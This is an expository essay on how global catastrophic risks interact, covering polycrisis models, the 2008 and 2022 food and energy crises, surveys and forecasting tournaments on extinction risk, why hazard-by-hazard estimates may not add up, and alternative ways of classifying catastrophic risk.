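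Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue in *Synchronous failure* that crises increasingly coincide because the systems involved are connected, and they describe three patterns. They object to calling such crises a "perfect storm" because the phrase implies that the crises coincide by chance.

In the first, "long fuse big bang", a stress builds up slowly until it exceeds what the system can cope with, and the system then changes abruptly. Suppose world grain reserves and trade can cover a shortfall of 100 million tonnes, and a slow decline in soil adds 5 million tonnes to the shortfall every year. Nobody goes hungry for twenty years, and in the twenty-first the system fails. A drought that destroys 30 million tonnes would be harmless in year five, when it would bring the shortfall to 55 million tonnes, but would cause a crisis in year fifteen, when it would bring the shortfall to 105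 million. An analyst who considered only the drought's size would predict the same effects in both years.

In the second pattern, "simultaneous stresses", two or more stresses act on one system. Homer-Dixon and colleagues ask whether the stresses cause one another and whether any one of them could overload the system alone. An outbreak of an insect-borne disease, for example, needs both the germ and the insect. They note that a full account of which combinations could overload the system would resemble a fault tree, except that the stresses are rarely independent.

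In the third pattern, the "ramifying cascade", the sudden failure of one part spreads through a tightly connected network. The three usually occur together. Slow stresses overload several systems, triggers push them into crisis at about the same time, and the crises worsen one another and spread. Homer-Dixon and colleagues attribute the growing danger to an economy that is large relative to the natural systems it uses, to faster and denser connections, and to the increasing similarity of technologies and institutions around the world.

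Their main examples are from 2008. The banking crisis coincided with a surge in the oil price, from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, then a fall to below $50 by December. They suggest that expensive petrol helped start the financial crisis, because many Americans with precarious finances had bought houses in distant suburbs and could no longer afford both the mortgage and the commute. The economist James Hamilton had found that in several American cities house prices in 2007 tended to fall where commutes were long and rise slightly near the centre, and foreclosures increased with distance from it.

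This evidence fits their account but does not establish it. If the buyers in distant suburbs also had the weakest finances, they would have defaulted more often even with cheap petrol. House prices there were also falling before petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, the threshold that Homer-Dixon and colleagues emphasise, though petrol had been getting more expensive for some time. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis.

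The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Expensive oil raised the cost of fertiliser and farm fuel, and encouraged farmers to grow crops for biofuel. Grain stocks were already low when a long drought in Australia cut supply. Brazil, India, Vietnam and other producers then banned some food exports, which pushed prices up further, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries. Researchers disagree about whether financial speculation also had a large effect.

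The food system recovered quickly, and the main wheat and maize exporters raised food production by 25 to 30 percent in the following year. The crisis caused a temporary surge in malnutrition, but the system kept feeding most people, so it is an example of linked hazards doing serious damage without a worldwide breakdown. Prices surged again after Russia banned grain exports in August 2010, and by the spring of 2011 they were about 20 percent above their 2008 level.

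### Stresses, triggers and polycrisis

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) reduced these patterns to a simpler model in *Global polycrisis*. Stresses are slow processes that weaken a system over years or decades, such as rising debt or a warming climate. Triggers are events lasting days or months, such as a large bankruptcy. A crisis occurs only when a trigger pushes a weakened system out of its usual range of behaviour.

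Lawrence and colleagues picture the system as a ball in a bowl. Small disturbances roll the ball about, but it stays in the bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a disturbance that was once harmless can send the ball over the edge. The crisis lasts until the ball returns or settles in another bowl. The new state may be stable but terrible. They give slavery and imperialism as examples of systems that caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable.

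"Global polycrisis: the causal mechanisms of crisis entanglement" uses its model to define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that have become causally entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. Crises that merely occur in the same year do not qualify. The word "polycrisis" became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. The paper's definition draws on Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk, which concerns harm that might happen, but a polycrisis is harm already under way.

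Crises can become entangled in three main ways:

- **Common stresses.** An ageing population, for instance, puts pressure on hospitals and on public finances at the same time.
- **Domino effects.** During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments spent heavily to protect incomes, and this spending contributed to inflation.
- **Feedbacks.** Economic turmoil can bring nationalist leaders to power, and their efforts to cut ties with the world economy can cause more turmoil.

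The first resembles a common-cause failure, and the second resembles a cascade. The feedbacks resemble the collapse of two coupled networks, in which damage passes back and forth between them.

Stresses change slowly enough for governments to monitor them, even if nobody can predict the triggers. Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) lists 14 stresses and suggests indicators for tracking them. It divides the world into nine systems, including food, energy, health and world order. Lawrence and colleagues used eight and described their list as one plausible way to divide "a messy reality", so the exact number of links between systems is not very meaningful.

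The model has a weakness like the one in Perrow's theory of accidents. If the only sign that a system was under heavy stress is that it later failed, the model can explain any crisis afterward but can't predict one. Homer-Dixon and colleagues recognized this problem in 2015. Their rule that a system fails when stress exceeds its coping capacity works only if researchers can measure the two separately. They can feasibly do this for grain stocks or bank capital, but it is much harder for public trust or relations between governments.

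### The food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022

Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, worked backwards from two crises to find out what an assessment would have needed to include. They called this "retrodiction" and based it on existing studies and two workshops, with no new measurements.

In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine triggered surges in food and energy prices. Food prices were already rising because economies were recovering from Covid-19 and supply chains were stretched. Floods in Pakistan and drought in the Horn of Africa added to the pressure. Energy prices also affect food prices directly, because energy, in the form of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, can account for 40 to 50 percent of the variable costs of growing crops in advanced economies. Over 60 million more people were in food crisis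 in 2022 than in 2021.

A study of a single hazard would have found only part of this.

| Crisis | Hazard studied alone | Other causes that the study could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Drought in Australia | Low grain stocks, expensive oil, the switch to biofuel crops, export bans |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Food prices already rising after Covid-19, stretched supply chains, floods and droughts elsewhere |

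A careful drought specialist could have included low grain stocks as a vulnerability. The export bans would have been harder, because governments imposed them after several other causes had already raised prices. To predict the bans, the specialist would have needed to model energy markets and politics as well as rainfall.

Gambhir and colleagues turned what they learned into a method with seven steps, which analysts can repeat or take in a different order:

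1. Describe the systems, including who controls them and who is vulnerable.
2. Map the links through which harm could pass between them.
3. List existing and possible responses.
4. Check the responses for side effects and weaknesses. New terminals for imported gas, for example, can replace Russian supplies but prolong dependence on gas.
5. Write storylines of how the risks could develop, with and without the responses.
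6. Simulate these storylines where suitable models exist.
7. Carry out the responses, monitor the results and revise the assessment.

They found that no single existing type of model could cover either crisis. Mathematical models can show how fast a shock might spread, but often leave out political decisions and the power of large companies. Written accounts can include these, but make it hard to compare the sizes of different risks. The seven steps captured many of the important causes of the 2008 and 2022 crises.

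This is weak evidence that the method works, because Gambhir and colleagues designed the steps by studying the same two crises. A fair test would apply the steps to a crisis that had not happened yet. Such a test would be hard to pass, since the IMF, the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did not foresee the 2008 food price rises even a year earlier.

Early trials have produced maps of risks but no probabilities. At workshops in the Volta basin in Ghana, officials, food producers and retailers linked droughts, floods, polluted water, debt and volatile food prices. They concluded that measures such as drought-resistant seed and farm subsidies treated the symptoms one at a time. The researchers found too little data to say how strong the links were. Applying every step of the method could take months or years, so Gambhir and colleagues suggest that people with less time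 use it as a checklist.

### Objections to case evidence

Researchers choose most of these cases because they ended badly. Suppose historians have studied twelve collapses, and ten of the societies faced several stresses at once. This would not be strong evidence that combined stresses are dangerous, because the same twelve collapses could have occurred whether societies under combined stresses usually collapsed or usually survived.

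| Societies | Collapses in history A | Collapses in history B |
|---|---|---|
| Under several stresses | 10 out of 100 (10%) | 10 out of 1,000 (1%) |
| Under one stress or none | 2 out of 100 (2%) | 2 out of 200 (1%) |

Case studies of collapsed societies cannot show on their own whether several stresses make collapse five times as likely or make no difference. That requires comparison with societies that survived, which are seldom the subject of case studies. The Late Bronze Age offers a limited comparison, because Egypt and Assyria also faced drought and survived for longer than their neighbours. But the drought affected Egypt less, so its survival is weak evidence of how well it coped.

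Entanglement is also easy to find after a crisis, because eight systems have 56 possible one-way links between them, enough to draw a path to almost any outcome. Lawrence and colleagues criticise the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks because the links come from surveys and show which risks people expect to occur together, not which risks cause others. Their own diagrams are also hypotheses until somebody measures the links, and they describe the parts that extend into the future as speculative.

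Researchers can check each causal link in the recent crises separately. The dates of export bans and the price of fertiliser are known, and governments and companies publish figures for grain stocks. There is good evidence that expensive energy raised food prices in 2008, although economists disagree about how much several other causes mattered. The recent cases are therefore much better evidence of how failures spread than the Late Bronze Age collapse, where the order of events is uncertain.

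Some critics say that "polycrisis" is a new name for ordinary history, in which crises have often overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the present polycrisis is not the first. They count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crises of 2008–09 as earlier global examples, and the cold, hunger and migration of 17th-century Europe as a regional one. They argue that today's is unprecedented because the world is more connected and human activity is destabilising the climate and ecosystems. They report that world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, but that figure is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation. Container traffic, which more than tripled between 2000 and 2020, is a better measure.

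These figures show that connections have grown, but not that crises have become more entangled. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggested testing this by listing the crises of the past century and looking for trends in their frequency, type and severity, but their 2015 article does not include such a list. Studying linked failures is useful either way, since links can matter even if they have always existed.

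A more optimistic objection is that societies have absorbed many such shocks and sometimes emerged stronger. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that crises can encourage innovation, but they describe the present as a race between worsening problems and people's improving ability to solve them, and do not claim to know the outcome. They add that earlier societies could often draw on outside help. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the rest of the world still had working economies, but a worldwide breakdown would leave no outside society to help.

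None of the past cases was a breakdown of that kind, so they can show how failures have spread but not how likely such a breakdown is today. The Bronze Age states, for example, had no nuclear weapons, but they also lacked satellites, vaccines and modern cargo ships.

Comparative datasets could at least address the selection problem. A useful one would include every society that faced a given kind of shock, whether or not it survived, and its compilers would define collapse before looking at the outcomes. Researchers could then ask whether large grain reserves or self-sufficient provinces made survival more likely. Lawrence and colleagues refer readers to 2023 work by Hoyer and others for more historical cases. They also borrowed their three forms of entanglement from ecologists who had compared thirty abrupt changes in a database of ecosystems. But a database of abrupt changes leaves out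 ecosystems that resisted change, so it can show how such changes are linked but not how often stress leads to one.

The crop records that Jehn and colleagues used are better in this respect, because they include ordinary harvests as well as disastrous ones. Records from the distant past are much less complete, and states with written records are easier to study than villages without them. There are also few cases. If five out of fifty comparable societies collapsed, the true rate could plausibly be about 3 to 22 percent. That range is too narrow if some of the fifty were neighbours that traded with one another, because their outcomes may have been linked.

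## Estimates made one hazard at a time

Too few societies have collapsed under comparable conditions to estimate the risk to humanity as a whole from past frequency, so most published figures are judgements. Researchers list hazards, ask experts or forecasters for the probability that each will cause a catastrophe by some date, and often ask for an overall probability too. Comparing the separate estimates with the overall one gives a rough check on how much risk respondents attribute to hazards outside the list or to combinations of those on it.

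If a list of hazards covers every possible cause of catastrophe, a person's estimate of the total risk should never exceed the sum of their estimates for each hazard, because every catastrophe falls under at least one of them. The total can be smaller, because the sum counts some futures twice when they fall under two hazards. If the total is larger, the list has gaps, the person left some catastrophes caused jointly by two hazards out of both estimates, or the answers are inconsistent.

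### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
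| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not given | 19% |

The eight extinction figures add up to 17.58 percent, or 16.58 percent without nuclear wars, which are already included in "all wars". If the remaining seven hazards were independent, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be about 15.6 percent. The respondents' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent, more than three points higher.

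The difference may arise because the list was not meant to be complete. Several respondents wrote in other dangers, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters and shortages of natural resources. They might also have been thinking of combinations, such as a war that starts an engineered pandemic, but the questionnaire had no question about these. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded skipped answers, although some may have meant zero, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

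### Toby Ord's table

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction as well as a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses most of his figures.

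| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers that people create, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
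| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

These parts add up to 19 percent, more than the total of one in six (16.7 percent). Ord argued that existential risks are more likely to be positively than negatively correlated, because a major war could raise many of them at once and better international cooperation could lower many. Positive correlation reduces the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, as it did in the ten-part system.

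The figures are too rough to show how large a correction Ord made. If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.8 percent, or 1 in 5.6, which also rounds to one in six. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI alone, the range would be about 3 to 30 percent, much wider than the two-point gap between the sum and the total.

More than a quarter of the sum comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, so Ord attributed a large share of the risk to dangers he could not name or chose not to estimate separately. The forum post also describes the AI row as ambiguous. A nuclear war caused by an AI system that destabilised nuclear strategy might belong in the AI row, the nuclear row, or neither. Anyone adding the rows would need to know where such a war was counted.

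Later writers often treat Ord's total as the chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, gives one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. This changes both the outcome and the date of Ord's estimate, and overstates the extinction risk he claimed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful exercise of this kind from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

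The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, people who did well at this gave lower estimates of catastrophe. That may mean they were better judges, or only that superforecasters know one another's views.

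The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers did not want participants to discuss how to make a deadly germ.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
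|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The estimates for individual hazards add up to 88 percent of the total for catastrophe but less than half of the total for extinction. The list omits climate change and non-nuclear war, which could explain part of the difference. Few people would expect those two to cause extinction directly, however, so either the superforecasters saw some other route to extinction or the two sets of figures are not comparable.

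The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median estimates for any cause were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, against 9 and 1 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' estimates for single hazards cannot be compared with their total, because the 6 percent is the median of all the experts, while the estimates for each hazard came from specialists in it. For extinction, the AI specialists gave 3 percent for AI, the nuclear specialists gave 0.55 percent for nuclear weapons, and seven specialists in biological risk gave 1.01 percent for pathogens.

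The participants' written arguments are more informative than their numerical estimates about how hazards interact. Hadshar reports that teams discussed AI causing disaster through nuclear weapons, engineered germs, supply chains, and the energy, food and financial systems. A forecaster who expected AI to start a nuclear war could reasonably have counted that risk under AI, nuclear weapons, or both.

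The answers to the biological questions support the same conclusion. Experts gave much higher figures than superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens, but the two groups roughly agreed about particular routes, such as a leak from a laboratory or an attack by a government. Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, suggests that the forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, which would combine two hazards.

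Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when later events are unlikely to embarrass them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved, all of them short-term, and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. But accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it is no reason to prefer one group's figure for extinction.

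### Why medians need not add

A group's median estimate of total risk can differ from the sum of its medians for individual hazards, even when each member's estimates are consistent. If three forecasters each believe that a different hazard is the only dangerous one, the group's median for every hazard will be low, but its median for the total will be high.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C | Any cause |
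|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Adding up the median estimates for separate hazards can understate or overstate the total risk. If three forecasters each give 3 percent to a different one of three hazards and nothing to the other two, all three put the total at 3 percent, but the medians add up to zero. If each forecaster instead gives 2 percent to two of the hazards and nothing to the third, each leaving out a different one, every total is 4 percent, but the medians add up to 6 percent.

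Medians do add up exactly if the forecasters come in the same order on every question, because the middle person is then the same each time. The tournament partly met this condition, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. But the answers were very spread out. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, with seven participants left out. With a spread that wide, even a little reordering between questions can make the sum of the medians differ from the median for the total. Adding medians is therefore a poor way to detect interactions, and the missing half of the superforecasters' extinction risk is weak evidence of them.

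If the same people answer every question and the categories do not overlap, the average estimates for each category add up exactly to the average of people's totals, even if those who give high estimates for one category give low ones for another. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average. If 99 people say 0.1 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the average is about 1 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent was 5 percent, and the average was 16.2 percent.

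The better check is to subtract the sum of each forecaster's parts from that forecaster's own total. If the total is well above the sum, the forecaster has either left something out of the parts or made an arithmetical mistake, and the organisers could ask which.

### How the wording changes the answer

Dividing a question into parts can also change what people believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with what they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The judged probability of description A rather than description B is

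P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when somebody reads A. When a description names specific cases, it reminds people of evidence that they would otherwise overlook, and support usually rises. People judge that a death from "natural causes" is less likely than the sum of their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, although the two must be equal.

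Suppose a respondent's evidence for "extinction by 2100" has a support of 2, against 98 for survival, so the respondent judges the probability to be 2 percent. If a questionnaire instead names eight ways for humanity to die out, and each has a support of 1 against 99, the respondent answers 1 percent eight times. The answers sum to 8 percent, four times the first estimate, although the respondent has learned nothing new. An assessment with twenty hazards could therefore produce a higher sum than one with six, only because its compilers divided the subject more finely.

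Sandberg and Bostrom named unpacking bias as a likely influence on their results. The bias pushes up the sum of the separate estimates, so it cannot explain why their respondents' estimate of the total was higher than that sum. The superforecasters' figures are also the opposite of what the bias would produce. Either the bias was small, perhaps because people who see all the questions try to keep their answers consistent, or a larger opposing effect hid it.

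Support theory also implies that people will underestimate the probability of anything a list doesn't name. A respondent who reads "nuclear war" and "engineered pandemic" will think about each, but may not think of an engineered pandemic during a nuclear war. Naming more hazards separately therefore tends to raise the estimates for individual hazards while leaving their combinations underestimated. These errors can offset each other in the total, which makes both harder to notice.

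The format of the answer can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower. Experts are probably less easily swayed, because they have usually thought about the subject before. But in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, says that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

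### Newer surveys

Several newer surveys cover AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that repeatedly answers questions about AI's progress and its overall effect on society. In the 2026 survey of a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5 percent before the event began, three times the figure for AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most.

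*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, the average estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes. That is five times the superforecasters' median in 2022, but the two figures may reflect similar opinions because one is an average and the other a median.

For its Global Risk Report, the United Nations asked more than 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries to rate the importance of 28 risks and describe how the risks affect one another. But their answers are perceptions, and an important risk is not always a probable one. Respondents may also link two risks because both are in the news, an objection Lawrence and colleagues raised to the World Economic Forum's maps.

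### Official assessments

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Congress ordered, summarises six hazards separately. For each, the researchers estimated the likelihood and consequences where they could, described the causes and uncertainty of the risk, and judged whether it would change over the next ten years. A summary can include one hazard as a cause of another, as when a warming climate makes new infections more likely. But separate summaries do not provide the probability that two hazards strike together, or the damage if they do.

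RAND's researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably rise further, while the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes stayed constant. They didn't need a joint model to conclude this, because if some risks are rising and none is falling, the total is rising too, unless the hazards increasingly occur together or prepare people for one another. Estimating how fast the total is rising, or which measure would reduce it most, would require a joint model.

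The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, describes the risks in its 2026 report as interconnected but gives each its own chapter. The World Academy of Art and Science lists the first two as climate change and biodiversity collapse. Warming destroys habitats and the loss of forests adds to warming, so a reader who added the damage estimates from both chapters could count the same lost forest twice.

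Separate chapters are easier to write and check, but the word "interconnected" in an introduction changes no figure in the chapters that follow.

### Whether a few hazards dominate

There is a good argument that the missing interactions hardly matter for extinction, because killing everybody is very hard. Scott Alexander makes this point in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, at least at first, and even the worst pandemic might miss some islands and isolated Amazonian tribes. He suggests that AI may be the exception, because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some teams in the tournament he discusses doubted this, noting that two million people live in the Sahara and that an AI system would have little reason to look for them.

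The estimates are consistent with this. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely people think a catastrophe from that hazard is to end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the result is about 18 percent for AI, under 2 percent for nuclear weapons and 0.2 percent for natural pathogens. In the 2008 survey, the median for a billion deaths from superintelligent AI was the same as the median for extinction, as if any AI disaster that large would kill everyone.

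If a hazard is powerful enough to kill everyone whatever state the world is in, P(C | H) is already close to 1, and food stocks, trade and the health of the banks make no difference to it. If such hazards also account for most of the risk, errors in estimating the risk from other hazards have little effect on the total. AI accounts for 0.38 percentage points of the superforecasters' 0.47 percent. If interactions tripled the risk from every other cause on their list, the total would rise to 0.65 percent, and AI would still account for well over half of it.

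The same assumption has a much larger effect on catastrophes that leave survivors. AI accounts for 2.13 of the 7.98 percentage points, so tripling the rest would raise the total to about 20 percent. The defence therefore works much better for extinction than for the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, and most official work, including RAND's, covers both.

Even for extinction, the defence assumes that the dominant hazards arise independently of everything else. P(C | H) cannot exceed 1, but P(H) may depend heavily on the state of the world. In a follow-up study with 22 participants, Karger's team asked those worried about AI which events by 2030 would most change their estimate. One of the main answers was a war between major powers. Karger suggested that such a war might speed up investment in AI and increase several of the dangers that come with it.

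In an invented example, such a war has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the probability of extinction from AI is 0.3 percent without it and 1.1 percent with it. The overall probability of extinction from AI is then 0.38 percent, the same as the superforecasters' figure. Preventing the war would reduce it by 0.08 percentage points, slightly more than the entire 0.074 percent they attributed to nuclear weapons. Every row of the hazard-by-hazard table could therefore be right, and the table could still mislead someone who used it to decide how much preventing war is worth. This affects priorities but not the total, provided that the forecasters accounted for the possibility of war when they estimated the risk from AI.

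Using these tables to show that a few hazards dominate is also circular, because someone who expects most extinctions to come at the end of a long decline, after a collapse with several causes, has no row in which to enter that belief. If the superforecasters' 1 percent for any cause is taken at face value, AI accounts for 38 percent of the risk, compared with 81 percent of the sum of the estimates for individual hazards. The tournament would also record no extinction by 2100 if civilisation collapsed in 2090 and the last survivors died in 2250. Its questions therefore favour fast, direct hazards over slow, indirect ones.

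Humanity's survival alone would be weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose somebody thinks the true risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is equally likely to be 0.38 percent or 3 percent. If humanity survives until then, that person should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to about 51 percent. Better evidence would have to come from the intermediate steps that could lead to extinction.

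Forecasters can supply some of it by answering conditional questions. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the probability of extinction from AI if machines able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, and the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2 to 1 percent. The organisers could also ask for the probability of extinction from AI given a major war, or given that another disaster had already killed a tenth of humanity. If the answers barely differed from the unconditional ones, the forecasters would at least agree with the defence.

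Records of how governments and companies behave under pressure would be better, because they do not depend on intuition about tiny probabilities. If laboratories cut safety testing when relations between countries worsen, or if armies use untested systems in wartime, then the wider system partly produces the most dangerous hazards, and estimating each one separately will miss what drives them. If safety practices stayed much the same through the pandemic of 2020 and the wars since, it would seem safer to assume that the hazards are independent.

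The other half of the disagreement depends partly on whether small groups of survivors recover. Historians and anthropologists know of small populations that lasted for centuries on remote islands and of others that died out. If groups of a few thousand usually recover, extinction by way of collapse is very unlikely, and most of the extinction risk comes from the direct hazards. If such groups often dwindle, the chance of collapse also matters for extinction, and interactions between hazards have their largest effect on that chance. But none of these past groups had to start again among the ruins of an industrial society, so even a complete record would leave wide uncertainty.

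## Ways to divide catastrophic risk other than by hazard

Nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact have different causes, but all three could kill most of their victims through famine. Each could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Analysts who assess hazards one at a time would estimate this famine three times, and might never ask how the world could feed itself during such a famine.

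Since 2018 researchers have proposed several other ways to divide catastrophic risk. All of them still include hazards, but they add the conditions that turn a hazard into a catastrophe, such as a fragile food supply or a government that failed to prepare.

### One food supply and three hazards

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each threat by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the way people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper lists 45 critical systems in levels, from physical conditions, cells and organs at the bottom to ecosystems, food, health care and utilities at the top.

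How a threat spreads matters because a crop failure confined to one region falls far short of a global catastrophe. Air and water can carry dust or toxins everywhere, and transport networks can carry germs. Some threats also copy themselves, as viruses, computer worms and persuasive ideas do. Failures to prevent or limit a catastrophe range from one person's short-term thinking to disputes between governments. In the Fukushima case, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

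In an asteroid catastrophe, people fail to deflect the asteroid, and the impact raises a dust cloud that spreads and blocks sunlight for so long that the food supply collapses. Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios by critical system and spread mechanism, and found that asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war all threaten food by reducing sunlight. They suggest studying the three together and considering foods that do not depend on photosynthesis. Mushrooms, for example, can grow on dead wood in the dark.

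Suppose, with invented figures, that a darkened sky would starve a billion people, and that a programme to produce food in low light would halve the deaths whatever had darkened the sky.

| Cause of the darkness | Chance this century | Average deaths without the programme | Average lives saved by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 5 million |
| Volcanic eruption | 1 in 500 | 2 million | 1 million |
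| Asteroid impact | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

An agency responsible only for asteroids would rather deflect them, which could save up to 10,000 lives on average, twice as many as the food programme would save from asteroids. But across all three hazards, the food programme saves about six million lives, 600 times as many as deflection. Counting the other hazards would make much less difference to an agency responsible for nuclear war, because nuclear war accounts for five of the six million. The classification is therefore most useful to people who study the rarer hazards. It needs no new theory of risk, because the benefits can be added across hazards, and the classification only prompts people to do so.

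The real gain could be smaller, because a nuclear war might destroy the factories, ports and governments needed to produce and distribute the food. Avin and colleagues do not estimate how much food these methods could supply. They also accept that a measure that helps against several hazards is not always a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard matter too.

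Some independent evidence suggests that food is a shared weakness. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which regions could best withstand nuclear war, asteroids, eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and two kinds of electromagnetic disturbance. Self-sufficiency, especially in food, was among the factors that helped most often, along with isolation, good government and decentralised infrastructure. No region was resilient against every hazard. Australia did best, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. The helpful factors also conflict. For example, an island that is hard for a virus to reach may also be hard to supply with fuel.

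Avin and colleagues left failures of prevention out of their tables because including them would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected animal diseases calls for different remedies from one that escapes from a laboratory, but both occupy the same cells. Avin and colleagues hope researchers will use the empty cells to look for dangers nobody has studied, though they concede even a complete search could not rule out surprises.

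### Catastrophes without a striking cause

A classification that starts from known scenarios, such as asteroids and pandemics, can miss disasters that have no obvious beginning. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an article first published in 2018, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on single spectacular events. They propose the formula

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

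Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The other three terms have much the same meaning here as they do among disaster specialists.

One way to divide catastrophic risk is to sort vulnerabilities, partly by legal ideas of responsibility. Some come with being human, such as the need to eat regularly. Others result from omission, negligence or intention. Everybody is exposed to a huge eruption because everybody lives on the Earth. Failing to set up a warning system or to invest public money in alternative foods is an omission. Dependence on a few staple crops counts as negligence, because people created it while pursuing something else. Laws cannot remove the need to eat, but governments could act on the other vulnerabilities.

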